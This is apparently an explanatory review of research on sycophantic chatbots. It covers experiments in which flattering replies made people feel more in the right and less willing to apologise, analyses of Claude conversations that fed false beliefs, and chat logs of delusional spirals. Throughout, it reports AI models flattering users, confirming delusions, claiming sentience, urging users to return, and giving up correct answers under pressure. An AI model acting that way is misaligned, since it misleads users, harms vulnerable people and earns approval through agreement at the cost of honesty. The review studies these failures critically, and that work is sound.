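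In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the author of one of four Reddit posts. The community had judged each author to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants did not know about either verdict. Half of them read GPT-4o's own reply, which took the author's side. The other half read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten in the same style to give the community's verdict and arguments. The researchers also made some replies sound like a close friend and others like a machine. The second experiment repeated the machine-like versions with 801 people and told some of them that a human had written the reply.

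The third experiment is closer to ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and kept those who could recall a real conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as excluding somebody or getting involved in someone else's business. After attention checks, 800 remained. Each participant discussed the conflict for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

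The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering reply or model compared with the critical one. The two trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Vignettes, tone varied | Vignettes, source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
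| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The flattered groups felt 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right, and were 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Cheng and colleagues also looked at the letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. This analysis was exploratory, but it measured something people did rather than how they rated themselves on a scale.

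Neither a friendlier tone nor the supposed author made a detectable difference to these judgments. Participants gave higher ratings to replies they thought a human had written, and trusted them more, but replies they attributed to an AI influenced them just as much. Labelling advice as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery.

Participants rated the quality of the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these ratings are more like a thumbs-up than a choice between two replies. The preference was consistent but not overwhelming. In the live chat, the gap of 0.46 points was about 9%, which implies that the disapproving model averaged about 5 out of 7. People apparently give decent ratings even to a chatbot that finds fault with them throughout a conversation.

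### Why flattery passes for objectivity

Many participants described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Cheng and colleagues found that people who talked to the flattering model mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked to the disapproving one. Neither model was impartial, since each one's verdict was fixed before the conversation started, but participants do not seem to have noticed this.

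Part of the explanation is probably that people tend to see computers as more neutral and authoritative than humans, as earlier research cited by Cheng and colleagues found. The flattering model also gave participants little reason to revise this view, since it suggested considering the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the disapproving model did. If a man remembers his sister as rude and reads in the model's reply that she was, he may well take the match as a sign of accuracy, even though the model got its facts from him.

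In the second vignette experiment, flattery had larger effects on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Their feeling of being right rose more, and their willingness to repair fell more. But the researchers measured this impression and did not assign it at random, so being persuaded by the reply could also have led people to call it objective.

### Would flattery beat a neutral reply?

All three experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, so the gap could come from flattery making people more stubborn, criticism making them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often read supposedly neutral replies as quiet approval.

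The live chat results are also hard to interpret because nobody had judged the conflicts that people brought to it. In the vignettes, a community's verdict supported the critical reply, whereas the disapproving model in the live chat was instructed to condemn whatever participants had done. Some participants had presumably behaved well and owed nobody an apology. For them, being less willing to apologise after talking to the flattering model would not be a harm.

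*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, compares a sycophantic model with a neutral one in a preregistered study of 1,099 people discussing conflict scenarios. To produce the neutral replies, the researchers had GPT-4o draft a reply without any instructions about whose side to take, then used a second pass to remove any remaining validating language. After one conversation, participants who had used the sycophantic model did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

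This result weakens the claim that a single flattering chat damages people's judgment, but does not refute it. Blaming the other person is a different measure from feeling in the right, since a man can decide that he behaved perfectly without thinking worse of his sister. A null result after one conversation also does not rule out effects that build up, such as the lower satisfaction with social life that Ibrahim and colleagues found over three weeks. Still, some of the difference in the *Science* paper, and possibly most of it, seems to have come from criticism making people reconsider. The whole difference matters to a company choosing between a flattering and a critical assistant, but one choosing between a flattering and a neutral assistant should expect a smaller difference.

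When the sycophantic model is compared with a neutral one, the preference for flattery holds up better than the harm does. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two models and then rated the support they had received. The sycophantic model scored higher on understanding and care by 0.54 standard deviations, on validation and recognition of strengths by 0.73, and on confidence about what to do next by 0.39. The models did not differ significantly on practical advice or new perspectives. A single rating of overall quality would combine these judgments, and the sycophantic model would probably be rated higher because of the first three.

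Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 participants each describe a personal situation and discuss it for three turns with each of three models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Participants saw the models in random order, labeled only A, B and C. When asked which model they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the order of the models nor the topic made a difference.

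People who chose the sycophantic model tended to cite feeling understood and an easy conversation rather than more useful advice. Those who chose the challenging model more often said it gave the most objective advice. In the *Science* experiments, by contrast, each person saw only one model, and people called both kinds objective. Seeing the alternatives seems to help some people recognise which model is independent, but most still pick the one that agrees with them, so the lack of a second reply to compare is only part of the problem with ratings.

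Three turns is a short trial, and wanting to continue a conversation is different from thinking it better. A person might prefer to chat with one friend and take advice from another. But companies that track how often people return are measuring much the same thing as this experiment did.

### Where approval runs out

The evidence suggests that an assistant cannot raise its ratings indefinitely by agreeing more with people. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one, which they call objective, was told to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful.

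Participants rated the objective version lowest. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified model. This adds to the *Science* experiments because nobody had instructed the objective version to disapprove of the user. But Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, so participants may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement.

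The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the unmodified one, which already agreed with users a good deal. More worryingly, they did not score significantly lower either. In separate tests, Naveed and Fain repeatedly pressed each version to accept false answers to factual questions. The unmodified model still ended up with the right answer 60% of the time, and the most sycophantic one 9% of the time. Participants were discussing opinions and had little opportunity to catch factual errors, and with about 50 people per version the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings. Even so, people evidently can rate a model highly when it is very poor at resisting pressure.

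Ratings do fall when flattery becomes lavish. Yu and Rau wrote replies to conflict scenarios at five levels: critical, neutral, mildly supportive, strongly approving, and glorifying. They analysed about 1,000 valid questionnaires. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical reply to the neutral or mildly supportive one, then declined as the approval grew stronger. Warmth also mostly peaked at mild support, except in scenarios about personal relationships, where the most effusive replies seemed warmer again. The participants were reading prepared scenarios, and people in the middle of their own quarrels may tolerate more flattery.

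Yu and Rau's levels increase praise and partisanship together, so we can't tell which of the two put people off. In the first vignette experiment in the *Science* paper, taking the user's side increased trust in the adviser's integrity by about 0.6 points when the reply sounded like a machine, and by almost nothing when it sounded like a close friend. The margin of error on this difference is wide, but the result suggests that agreement is more credible when the reply isn't obviously charming.

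Users' complaints also focus on the model's charm. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, by Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Users listed words such as "Beautiful", "Perfect" and "Fantastic" as signs of flattery, and some concluded that they could no longer trust any of the model's assessments. The researchers searched for posts about flattery and related subjects, so their sample is a poor guide to how many users mind it. Using word lists, they estimate that about 9.5% of the discussion in the sample was negative about such behaviour and about 10% was positive. Some of the people who welcomed it were dealing with trauma or isolation.

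Several users worked around the praise by telling the model to be blunt, and one had learned to skim past the compliments. This saves time but doesn't stop the model from agreeing too readily, which took more work to detect. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately gave it weak business ideas and found that it supported those too. Few people would think to test the model this way during a family quarrel.

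Two cases in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) show the difference between flattery that stands out and flattery that fits what the user already thinks. One user needed help dismissing a colleague, and ChatGPT wrote an email that cast the colleague as a villain and ended like a motivational speech. The exaggeration was obvious because the user had never thought of the colleague that way. Another user was in conflict with a colleague and suspected disrespect. ChatGPT confirmed every suspicion, and the user realised only later, though before acting on the mistake, that there had been little to be suspicious about.

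None of these studies varies praise and agreement independently in the same conversation, so we can only infer their separate effects from several imperfect comparisons. Those comparisons show a fairly consistent pattern. Users tend to give low ratings to compliments they can see they haven't earned, especially about work or technical questions, and high ratings to a calm reply that accepts their account of events and draws the conclusion they were hoping for.

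## How do people rate conversations that feed false beliefs?

Researchers cannot ethically recruit people who suspect that their neighbours are spying on them and give half of them a chatbot that agrees. The best evidence on how people rate such conversations therefore comes from ordinary use, mostly from an analysis of Claude by Sharma and colleagues. The analysis covers far more people than the experiments on flattery, but its results are correlations because nobody assigned the users to one kind of reply or another.

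### Sorting 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues graded each conversation for three kinds of disempowerment potential, which is its risk of distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions:

- Reality distortion potential is the risk that a user comes away with a false picture of the world. In a mild case, Claude fails to correct a wrong statistic. In a severe one, it confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
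- Value judgment distortion potential arises when users hand moral questions over to Claude. Mild cases involve an occasional request for its opinion, and severe ones involve statements such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".
- Action distortion potential arises when Claude takes over decisions that depend on the user's values. In some conversations it wrote every message of a courtship and told the user how many hours to wait before sending each one.

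A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. When it graded the potential for distortion as moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as an expression of regret or an action based on a false belief. Sharma and colleagues call these cases actualized.

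The researchers checked the grades against human labels on a test set, and more than 95% of Opus's grades fell within one level of the human grade. This standard allows Opus to grade a conversation mild when the human graded it moderate, or the reverse, but the later analysis of ratings depends on the boundary between those two levels.

The table shows how often each kind occurred in the December 2025 sample, using figures from Anthropic's summary of the research. It also shows how users rated such conversations in a separate sample.

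| Kind of distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate in actualized cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Well below average |

Severe cases are rare on every scale. About five in six conversations with at least moderate potential for reality distortion are moderate, as are nearly all of those with at least moderate potential for action distortion. The thumbs-up rates combine moderate and severe cases. If the rated sample has a similar mix, most of the users behind those rates had questionable beliefs that went unchallenged, and a minority had full-blown delusions.

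### Which conversations users liked

Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which a user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then compared the share of thumbs-ups in each group with the share overall. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average on all three scales, and the pattern held across subjects.

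In cases where harm had actually occurred, users who had visibly adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, while users who had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of distortion gave much lower ones.

People who regret a conversation can correct their rating only if they discover the harm, and some harms are much easier to discover than others. A man who sends his former girlfriend a message that Claude wrote may find within the hour that she has blocked him, but a man who has come to believe that the police are watching him gets no such sign of harm. In the severe cases, users had built explanations that no event could contradict, and they treated each confirmation from Claude as further proof. Ratings made in hindsight would therefore reveal many regretted messages but few false beliefs.

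In the December sample, actualized reality distortion, where users visibly held false beliefs, was more common than actualized action distortion. It appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, compared with about 1 in 5,600. The classifiers found no actualized distortion of value judgments in that sample, so the low thumbs-up rate for that category may be based on few conversations.

However, the split partly follows from how the two groups were defined. The classifiers often identified a distorted action by a remark such as "I regretted it instantly", and someone who writes that is unlikely to press thumbs-up. They identified an adopted belief partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which is close to a compliment. The ratings are not independent evidence of how the two groups felt, but they do show that a company looking only at its thumbs data would have no reason to worry about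 users who adopted false beliefs.

Ratings can also miss regret that comes later. Some of the users who gave above-average approval may have come to regret a message without going back to change their thumbs-up.

### What the thumbs leave open

Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and Anthropic notes that those who do may not be typical. People tend to rate conversations that were unusually good or bad. If delighted believers rate their conversations and doubtful users leave without rating, approval will be higher among raters than among users in general. This is a serious problem for measuring what users think, but much less of one for the question of how ratings affect training, because a company that trains on user ratings uses only those it receives.

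A thumbs-up also doesn't show that the user would have disliked a more sceptical reply. Sharma and colleagues had no alternative replies to compare, and a preference model they tested separately did not strongly favour either kind. Because the ratings apply to the whole conversation, they don't show which part pleased the user. Someone might press thumbs-up because Claude wrote an excellent letter to his landlord, even if Claude went on to support his false belief that the landlord has secret employers.

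Timing could also help explain the higher approval. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. If users also became more satisfied with Claude over that year for unrelated reasons, such as better code, the later months would have both more of these conversations and more thumbs-ups. These conversations could then get above-average approval even if users liked them no better than others from the same month. Sharma and colleagues compare approval with a single average for the whole period, which doesn't rule this out.

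The rise is hard to explain because Anthropic says that sycophantic behaviour has declined from one generation of Claude to the next, which should have lowered the figure. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Fewer people may also have sent a thumbs-down about simple failures as the models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the remaining feedback.

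The most important doubt is whether the beliefs in these conversations were false. In one group of conversations with moderate potential, Claude confidently diagnosed a husband or wife as abusive after hearing only one side. Claude had no basis for such certainty, but some of those spouses surely were abusive, and their partners had good reason to be grateful for the support. The classifiers could judge whether Claude was overconfident, but had no way to check whether the spouse was abusive. Some of the extra approval probably went to replies that happened to be right.

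None of these doubts gives a reason to think that users dislike having false beliefs confirmed. If they generally disliked it, as they dislike being insulted, their ratings should show it. The evidence is good enough to conclude that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do not flag such conversations, but too weak to show how strongly users prefer them.

### Six replies that would each pass

False beliefs tend to build up over many exchanges, and they can do so without any single reply looking bad.

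Suppose a woman tells an assistant that two colleagues stopped talking when she walked into the office kitchen. The assistant replies that this sounds hurtful and asks how she is feeling. She says her work laptop has been slow ever since and asks whether employers can monitor laptops. The assistant answers, correctly, that many can, and that monitoring software sometimes slows a machine down. She then asks for a table to record incidents, and the assistant makes one with columns for the date, the people present, what happened, and links to earlier incidents.

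A week later, she pastes in twelve entries, including one about a white van that parked outside her flat twice, and asks whether there is a pattern. The assistant answers that most of the entries fall within two days of a meeting with her manager, but that this proves nothing by itself. She says her mother thinks she is imagining things. The assistant replies that it is painful when somebody close doesn't believe you. Finally, she asks for an email to the personnel department, and the assistant writes a clear, polite one asking the company to stop the surveillance.

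A rater who saw these replies one at a time would find little to object to. Each is sympathetic, accurate, or useful for what she asked, and one warns about weak evidence. But the assistant never mentions that old laptops are slow, that people often break off a private conversation when someone comes in, or that vans make deliveries. The table has a column for links between incidents, though nobody has established that there are any. She also records only suspicious events, so the table can't show her that white vans also park outside on uneventful days.

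A rater who read the whole conversation could see that none of the six replies offered an ordinary explanation, and that only small changes were needed. The sympathy about the kitchen could stay as it was. The answer about laptops could have mentioned more common causes of slowness, and the answer about the pattern could have explained why a list of suspicious events will always look suspicious.

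Asking the woman to rate the whole conversation would not help much. Sharma and colleagues studied ratings of whole conversations, and users who had adopted false beliefs still approved. Reading more of the conversation helps only if the reader doesn't already share the belief. She might well rate the conversation higher than any of the six replies, because by the end she feels she has made progress.

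Companies and researchers often look at short stretches of conversation too. Anthropic says that its safeguards operate mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Even in studies of delusional conversations, an AI judge commonly gets only a few earlier messages as context. If a judge assessed the woman's email with the three messages before it, its context would include her request and the exchange about her mother, but not the kitchen, the laptop or the table.

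### What real delusional conversations look like

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm connected with chatbot use. One of them died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

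Moore and colleagues, who include a psychiatrist, wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain. The codes cover behavior by the user, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing isolation, and by the chatbot, such as dismissing counterevidence or claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash applied the codes to every message. It agreed moderately well with the majority of human annotators, with a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.61.

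Sycophancy was the most common category and appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. About 37.5% of their messages gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance, and 21.2% implied that the chatbot was sentient. But another of the most common sycophancy codes, at 36.3%, was summarising what the user had just said, which good listeners often do. Moore and colleagues warn that several of their codes describe behaviour that also occurs in healthy conversations.

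The researchers noticed that the chatbot would restate the user's idea, extend it a little, and then explain how important it was. For example, one user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might count against its being sentient. The chatbot offered to explore this further and called it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". A single reply like this is ordinary flattery, and many raters would see a friendly assistant encouraging a curious person. If it happens every day for months, the user may conclude that he has made a historic discovery. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel.

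These people differ from the believers in the thumbs data because they, or their families, eventually recognised that something had gone wrong. Moore and colleagues do not report how the participants had rated their conversations, so readers can't tell from the logs when approval would have turned into regret. Recognising the harm doesn't always end the attachment. One participant, after deciding that the chatbot might have lied, wrote to it that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". This person might have rated the conversations favourably even in hindsight.

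The sample has no comparison group, and people volunteered because they had been through something terrible. The logs therefore show what such conversations contain, but not how common they are or how often the same chatbot behaviour has no particular consequence.

### Sympathy and acceptance of the premise

Experiments with simulated users can compare matched conversations with and without a delusion, which the logs do not allow. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used 40 published reports of chatbot-reinforced delusions to build 30 fictional users. A language model played each user in two versions of a 16-turn conversation. In both, the user's distress grew until the user talked about self-harm or harming others. In one version, the user also held a delusion, such as believing that the AI was sentient or that the user had a divine mission. Repeating this across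 six models and several kinds of instructions produced 4,200 conversations.

With no special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61%. The three smaller models also directed users to outside help less often when the user was deluded. In the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B, one of the three, suggested outside help in 37.2% of its replies to users who were only distressed and in 8.3% of its replies to users who were also deluded.

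When the researchers had the failing models assess the user's state before replying, the models detected the distress about equally often in both versions. Aquilina and colleagues looked for an explanation in the earlier replies instead, and distinguished sympathy with the user's emotions (as in reply B about the quarrel with the sister) from acceptance of the user's premise (as in reply A).

Unbroken runs of sympathy went with fewer suggestions of help, but to the same extent in both versions, so sympathy could not explain the difference. Runs of accepting the user's premise could, because they went with slightly more suggestions of help when the user was only distressed (a correlation of 0.26) and clearly fewer when the user was deluded (−0.44). An assistant that accepts that a user has been unable to sleep since losing his job can naturally suggest a doctor, but after going along for ten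 exchanges with the idea that doctors are part of a conspiracy, it can hardly recommend one. Aquilina and colleagues call this accumulated agreement "narrative debt".

Accepting a delusion's premise early in a conversation may cause a model to fail to intervene later, but this is a hypothesis. The two could also be correlated because a model that doesn't recognise a delusion is likely both to accept its premise and to fail to intervene. To test the hypothesis, researchers could take one unfinished conversation, change whether the earlier replies accepted the premise, and compare what the model does next.

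Clinical guidance on psychosis recommends acknowledging a person's distress without agreeing with the delusion. This distinction is useful to anyone writing instructions for raters, because a rater who scores only empathy will miss it. In the delusional conversations, 73 to 81% of the open models' emotionally validating replies also confirmed a delusion or enabled harm. But a model can respond to emotions without confirming delusions. GPT-5.5 rarely confirmed them and was also less dismissive of emotions than Claude Haiku 4.5. No real users rated these replies, so the study can't show whether a deluded person would have liked GPT-5.5's replies as much as agreement.

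### Warning signs come in clusters

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to follow such patterns across whole conversations. They built detectors for eight things a chatbot might do, including claiming emotions, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, and promising to agree with the user whatever happens. Endorsing a delusion is not among the eight, although promising to agree comes close. They applied the detectors to 6,237 chatbot replies in 705 conversations from the same group of people that Moore and colleagues studied.

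Their best detector found at least one of the eight warning signs in 14.9% of the replies, compared with 1.5% in a sample of ordinary chatbot use. After the chatbot claimed to have emotions, its next reply was about 3.6 times as likely as an average reply to make such a claim. After it asked the user to stay or come back for the chatbot's own sake, its next reply was 7.3 times as likely as average to do so. Different warning signs also tended to appear together in the same reply.

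These replies may cluster simply because some conversations are much worse than others, so the figures don't show that one such reply leads to the next. Suppose a warning sign appears at random in half of the replies in a tenth of the conversations, and never in the others. It then appears in 5% of all replies but in 50% of the replies that follow one containing it, even though no reply influenced any other.

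A chatbot's single claim to have feelings may be a figure of speech, and Akpinar and colleagues stress that one detection is not evidence of harm. Repeated detections are better evidence of what kind of conversation it is, but they still describe the chatbot's behaviour and not the user's condition. For example, two people could receive the same forty affectionate messages, but one of them might be using the chatbot to write a novel. No study has yet established which patterns predict harm to the user.

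### Did the users already believe it?

Many of the Claude users whose persecution stories grew elaborate already had suspicions when they started, and they repeatedly asked Claude to confirm them. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or health records, so they could not tell which participants had been vulnerable before they used a chatbot.

In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient, and all 19 users at some point treated it as sentient. They are unlikely to have believed this about a particular chatbot before using it. One participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. This suggests that the chats supplied at least the content of the belief, even if the person was already vulnerable.

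*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how users and chatbots influenced each other over time in the logs of 19 participants. The users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them lasted longer. The strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own messages, so an early agreement can easily persist after the user has moved on. This fits the idea that users introduce delusions and chatbots keep them going. But these are statistical patterns in conversations that all went badly, and they cannot show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

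Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, tried to compare people with and without such beliefs. They had a language model imitate Reddit users from five posts each, and had these imitations talk with three other models for 34 turns. Some of the users posted frequently in forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences, while others discussed subjects such as cooking and physics. Delusion-related language increased over the conversation in the first group, and stayed level or declined in the second. The increase was much smaller when the researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies to the amount of such language.

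This suggests that prior beliefs and the chatbot's replies both matter, but it is weak evidence about people. A model told to imitate an anxious person's concerns may produce more of them the longer it runs. Also, the classifier used to measure delusional language was trained to tell the forums apart from others, and some of the forums were about depersonalization and excessive daydreaming, which are not delusions.

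A person's rating may hardly depend on whether he held a false belief before the conversation or got it from the chatbot. Someone who arrives convinced that he is under surveillance will welcome agreement, and so will someone the chatbot has just convinced. Both may press thumbs-up, and the preference labels will look the same. But the reply may have done very different amounts of harm. The man who arrived convinced might have stayed that way whatever the chatbot wrote, or he might have listened if it had disagreed, because he had come to it for an opinion.

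## Why does emotional dependence not show in ratings of a reply or a conversation?

Even someone who reads every word of a conversation can miss emotional dependence. It is often easier to tell that an assistant has fed a false belief, because every agreement is in the transcript. Suppose that one night in March the lonely student complains to her chatbot about a seminar. The chatbot is kind and funny about it, suggests that she talk to her tutor, and wishes her good night. A careful rater would approve of this conversation, and so would she. But the transcript doesn't show that she has had one like it every night since November, or that a friend has given up inviting her out.

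Dependence is a pattern in how a person lives over weeks or months. The person loses other sources of support, becomes distressed when the chatbot is unavailable, and struggles to make decisions without it. Ratings are a poor way to detect this, partly because there is no reply to rate when the service is down. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, warn that the harms of repeated use "may not be discernible from interactions with the model alone". Users do sometimes reveal their dependence, for example by writing that they can't get through a day without the assistant, which is at the severe end of the scale Sharma and colleagues used. But on most evenings the student has no reason to mention being dependent.

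### Useful reliance and dependence

Frequent use alone does not show that somebody is dependent. The 24 participants in *Generative Confidants* used generative AI for emotional support at least once a week. All of them cited its convenience, and many valued its constant availability. A nurse on night shifts might talk to a chatbot at four in the morning because her friends are asleep, but still see them at the weekend. She may send as many messages as the student and give the same ratings. If the service closed, she would be annoyed, but the student would have nobody to talk to.

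*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research on the companion app Replika, whose users reported intense feelings of loss after the company abruptly altered or ended the relationship. Their grief shows that they were attached, but not that the attachment was bad for them, since people also grieve for good friends. Grief is stronger evidence of dependence if the person had also withdrawn from other people or could no longer make ordinary decisions.

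Some users recognise their dependence and look for help. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to sort posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. They classed 176 posts as mainly about addiction, dependency or the displacement of relationships, and another 153 as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. People who post in a forum about addiction have usually already decided that they have a problem, so these counts don't show how common dependence is.

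In one of the posts, an isolated user described being addicted for about a year, until the chatbot wrote something so repellent that the user felt guilt and shame and saw a reason to stop. If the user had rated every reply, that one might have received the lowest rating, even though it may have helped end the dependence.

### How a pleasant chat affects the next conversation

Talking to a chatbot could gradually replace talking to friends if it made friends seem less necessary or more tiring. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tests this in three single-session studies and then examines longer use.

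In the first study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they wanted when seeking advice, either from somebody close to them or from an AI. People wanted much more understanding and care from somebody close (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations), and more validation (0.64), but wanted practical advice about equally from both. The second study is the comparison in which the sycophantic model outscored the neutral one on understanding and care, validation, and confidence about what to do next, but not on practical advice. The sycophantic model was therefore giving people the kinds of support they said they wanted mostly from friends and family.

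In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed their situation with one of the two models, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic model expected to need more effort to be understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough (by 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when the person they named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

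These effects on predictions are small, and the researchers did not observe the later conversations. Feeling that one has talked enough can also be good for a person. But a user who feels she has finished with a subject is likely to rate the chat highly, and she also has less reason to call a friend, which can weaken the friendship.

### Three weeks of highly rated conversations

Ibrahim and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 1,364 American adults, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or were in a control group without AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. They chose from topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The models kept no memory of earlier conversations.

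The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one. The effect sizes are in standard deviations.

| Measure | When participants answered | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | After each session | Higher, and rising faster |
| Helpfulness of the conversation | After each session | Higher |
| Feeling better afterwards | After each session | Higher |
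| Intention to act on the advice | After each session | Higher |
| Certainty about one's own view | After each session | No significant difference |
| Preference for close people over the AI as advisers | Weekly | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 (0.19) |
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | During the three weeks | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (0.20) |
| Time spent with others | During the three weeks | No significant difference (−0.03) |
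| Feeling understood by other people | Before and after the trial | No significant difference (−0.08) |

The sycophantic model did better on every session measure where the two groups differed. A company that compared the models by these answers would choose the sycophantic one, and wouldn't learn from them that its users were less satisfied with their social lives. Participants gave these answers after whole conversations, so the result isn't due to judging single replies out of context.

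Ibrahim and colleagues suggest why the two sets of answers diverge. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on social satisfaction, whereas feeling understood by the AI did not account for it on its own. If this is right, the chatbot lowered social satisfaction by making friends look worse in comparison. Ratings of the chatbot alone can't record that change in how people see their friends.

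The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers could randomly assign the models but not how understood people felt. Someone disappointed in a friend for an unrelated reason would report both a smaller gap and lower satisfaction. The sycophantic group also did not feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did, although we might expect that difference if friends had come to look much worse.

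The effects are small. A difference of 0.20 standard deviations means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the sycophantic model would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the models made no difference. The researchers had registered social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome, so the result needs repeating. The study also compared one AI with another, so it doesn't show that people would have been happier without a chatbot.

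The trial also doesn't show that anybody became dependent. Participants spent as much time with others as the comparison would predict, and they still preferred human advisers, though less strongly. But the trial lasted only three weeks, and many commercial chatbots remember their users, which may strengthen the attachment. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, so the researchers worry about what small shifts could add up to across hundreds of millions of users. This is a fair reason for more research, but the size of the small effect on each user is still uncertain, so the combined effect is also uncertain.

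### Heavy use of ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined data from ordinary use with a four-week trial. They began with two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation. The "power users" had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the second group was a random sample of its users. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as affection, loneliness or pet names, without any person reading them.

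Most power users showed such signs rarely or never, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. The team also followed about 6,000 power users over three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, most showed the signs about as often or less often over time, but a minority showed them more often. The researchers could see these trends only because they linked each person's conversations over time, which a person rating a single conversation can't do. They could not tell whether the model or something else in the users' lives had caused the increase.

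The results of a survey with 4,076 responses were similar. Power users were slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend and to be distressed by changes in its voice or personality, though only a minority of either group considered it a friend. Users chose whether to answer, so the survey may have missed both indifferent users and the most troubled ones.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, of whom 981 finished. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They were randomly assigned to one of nine conditions, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

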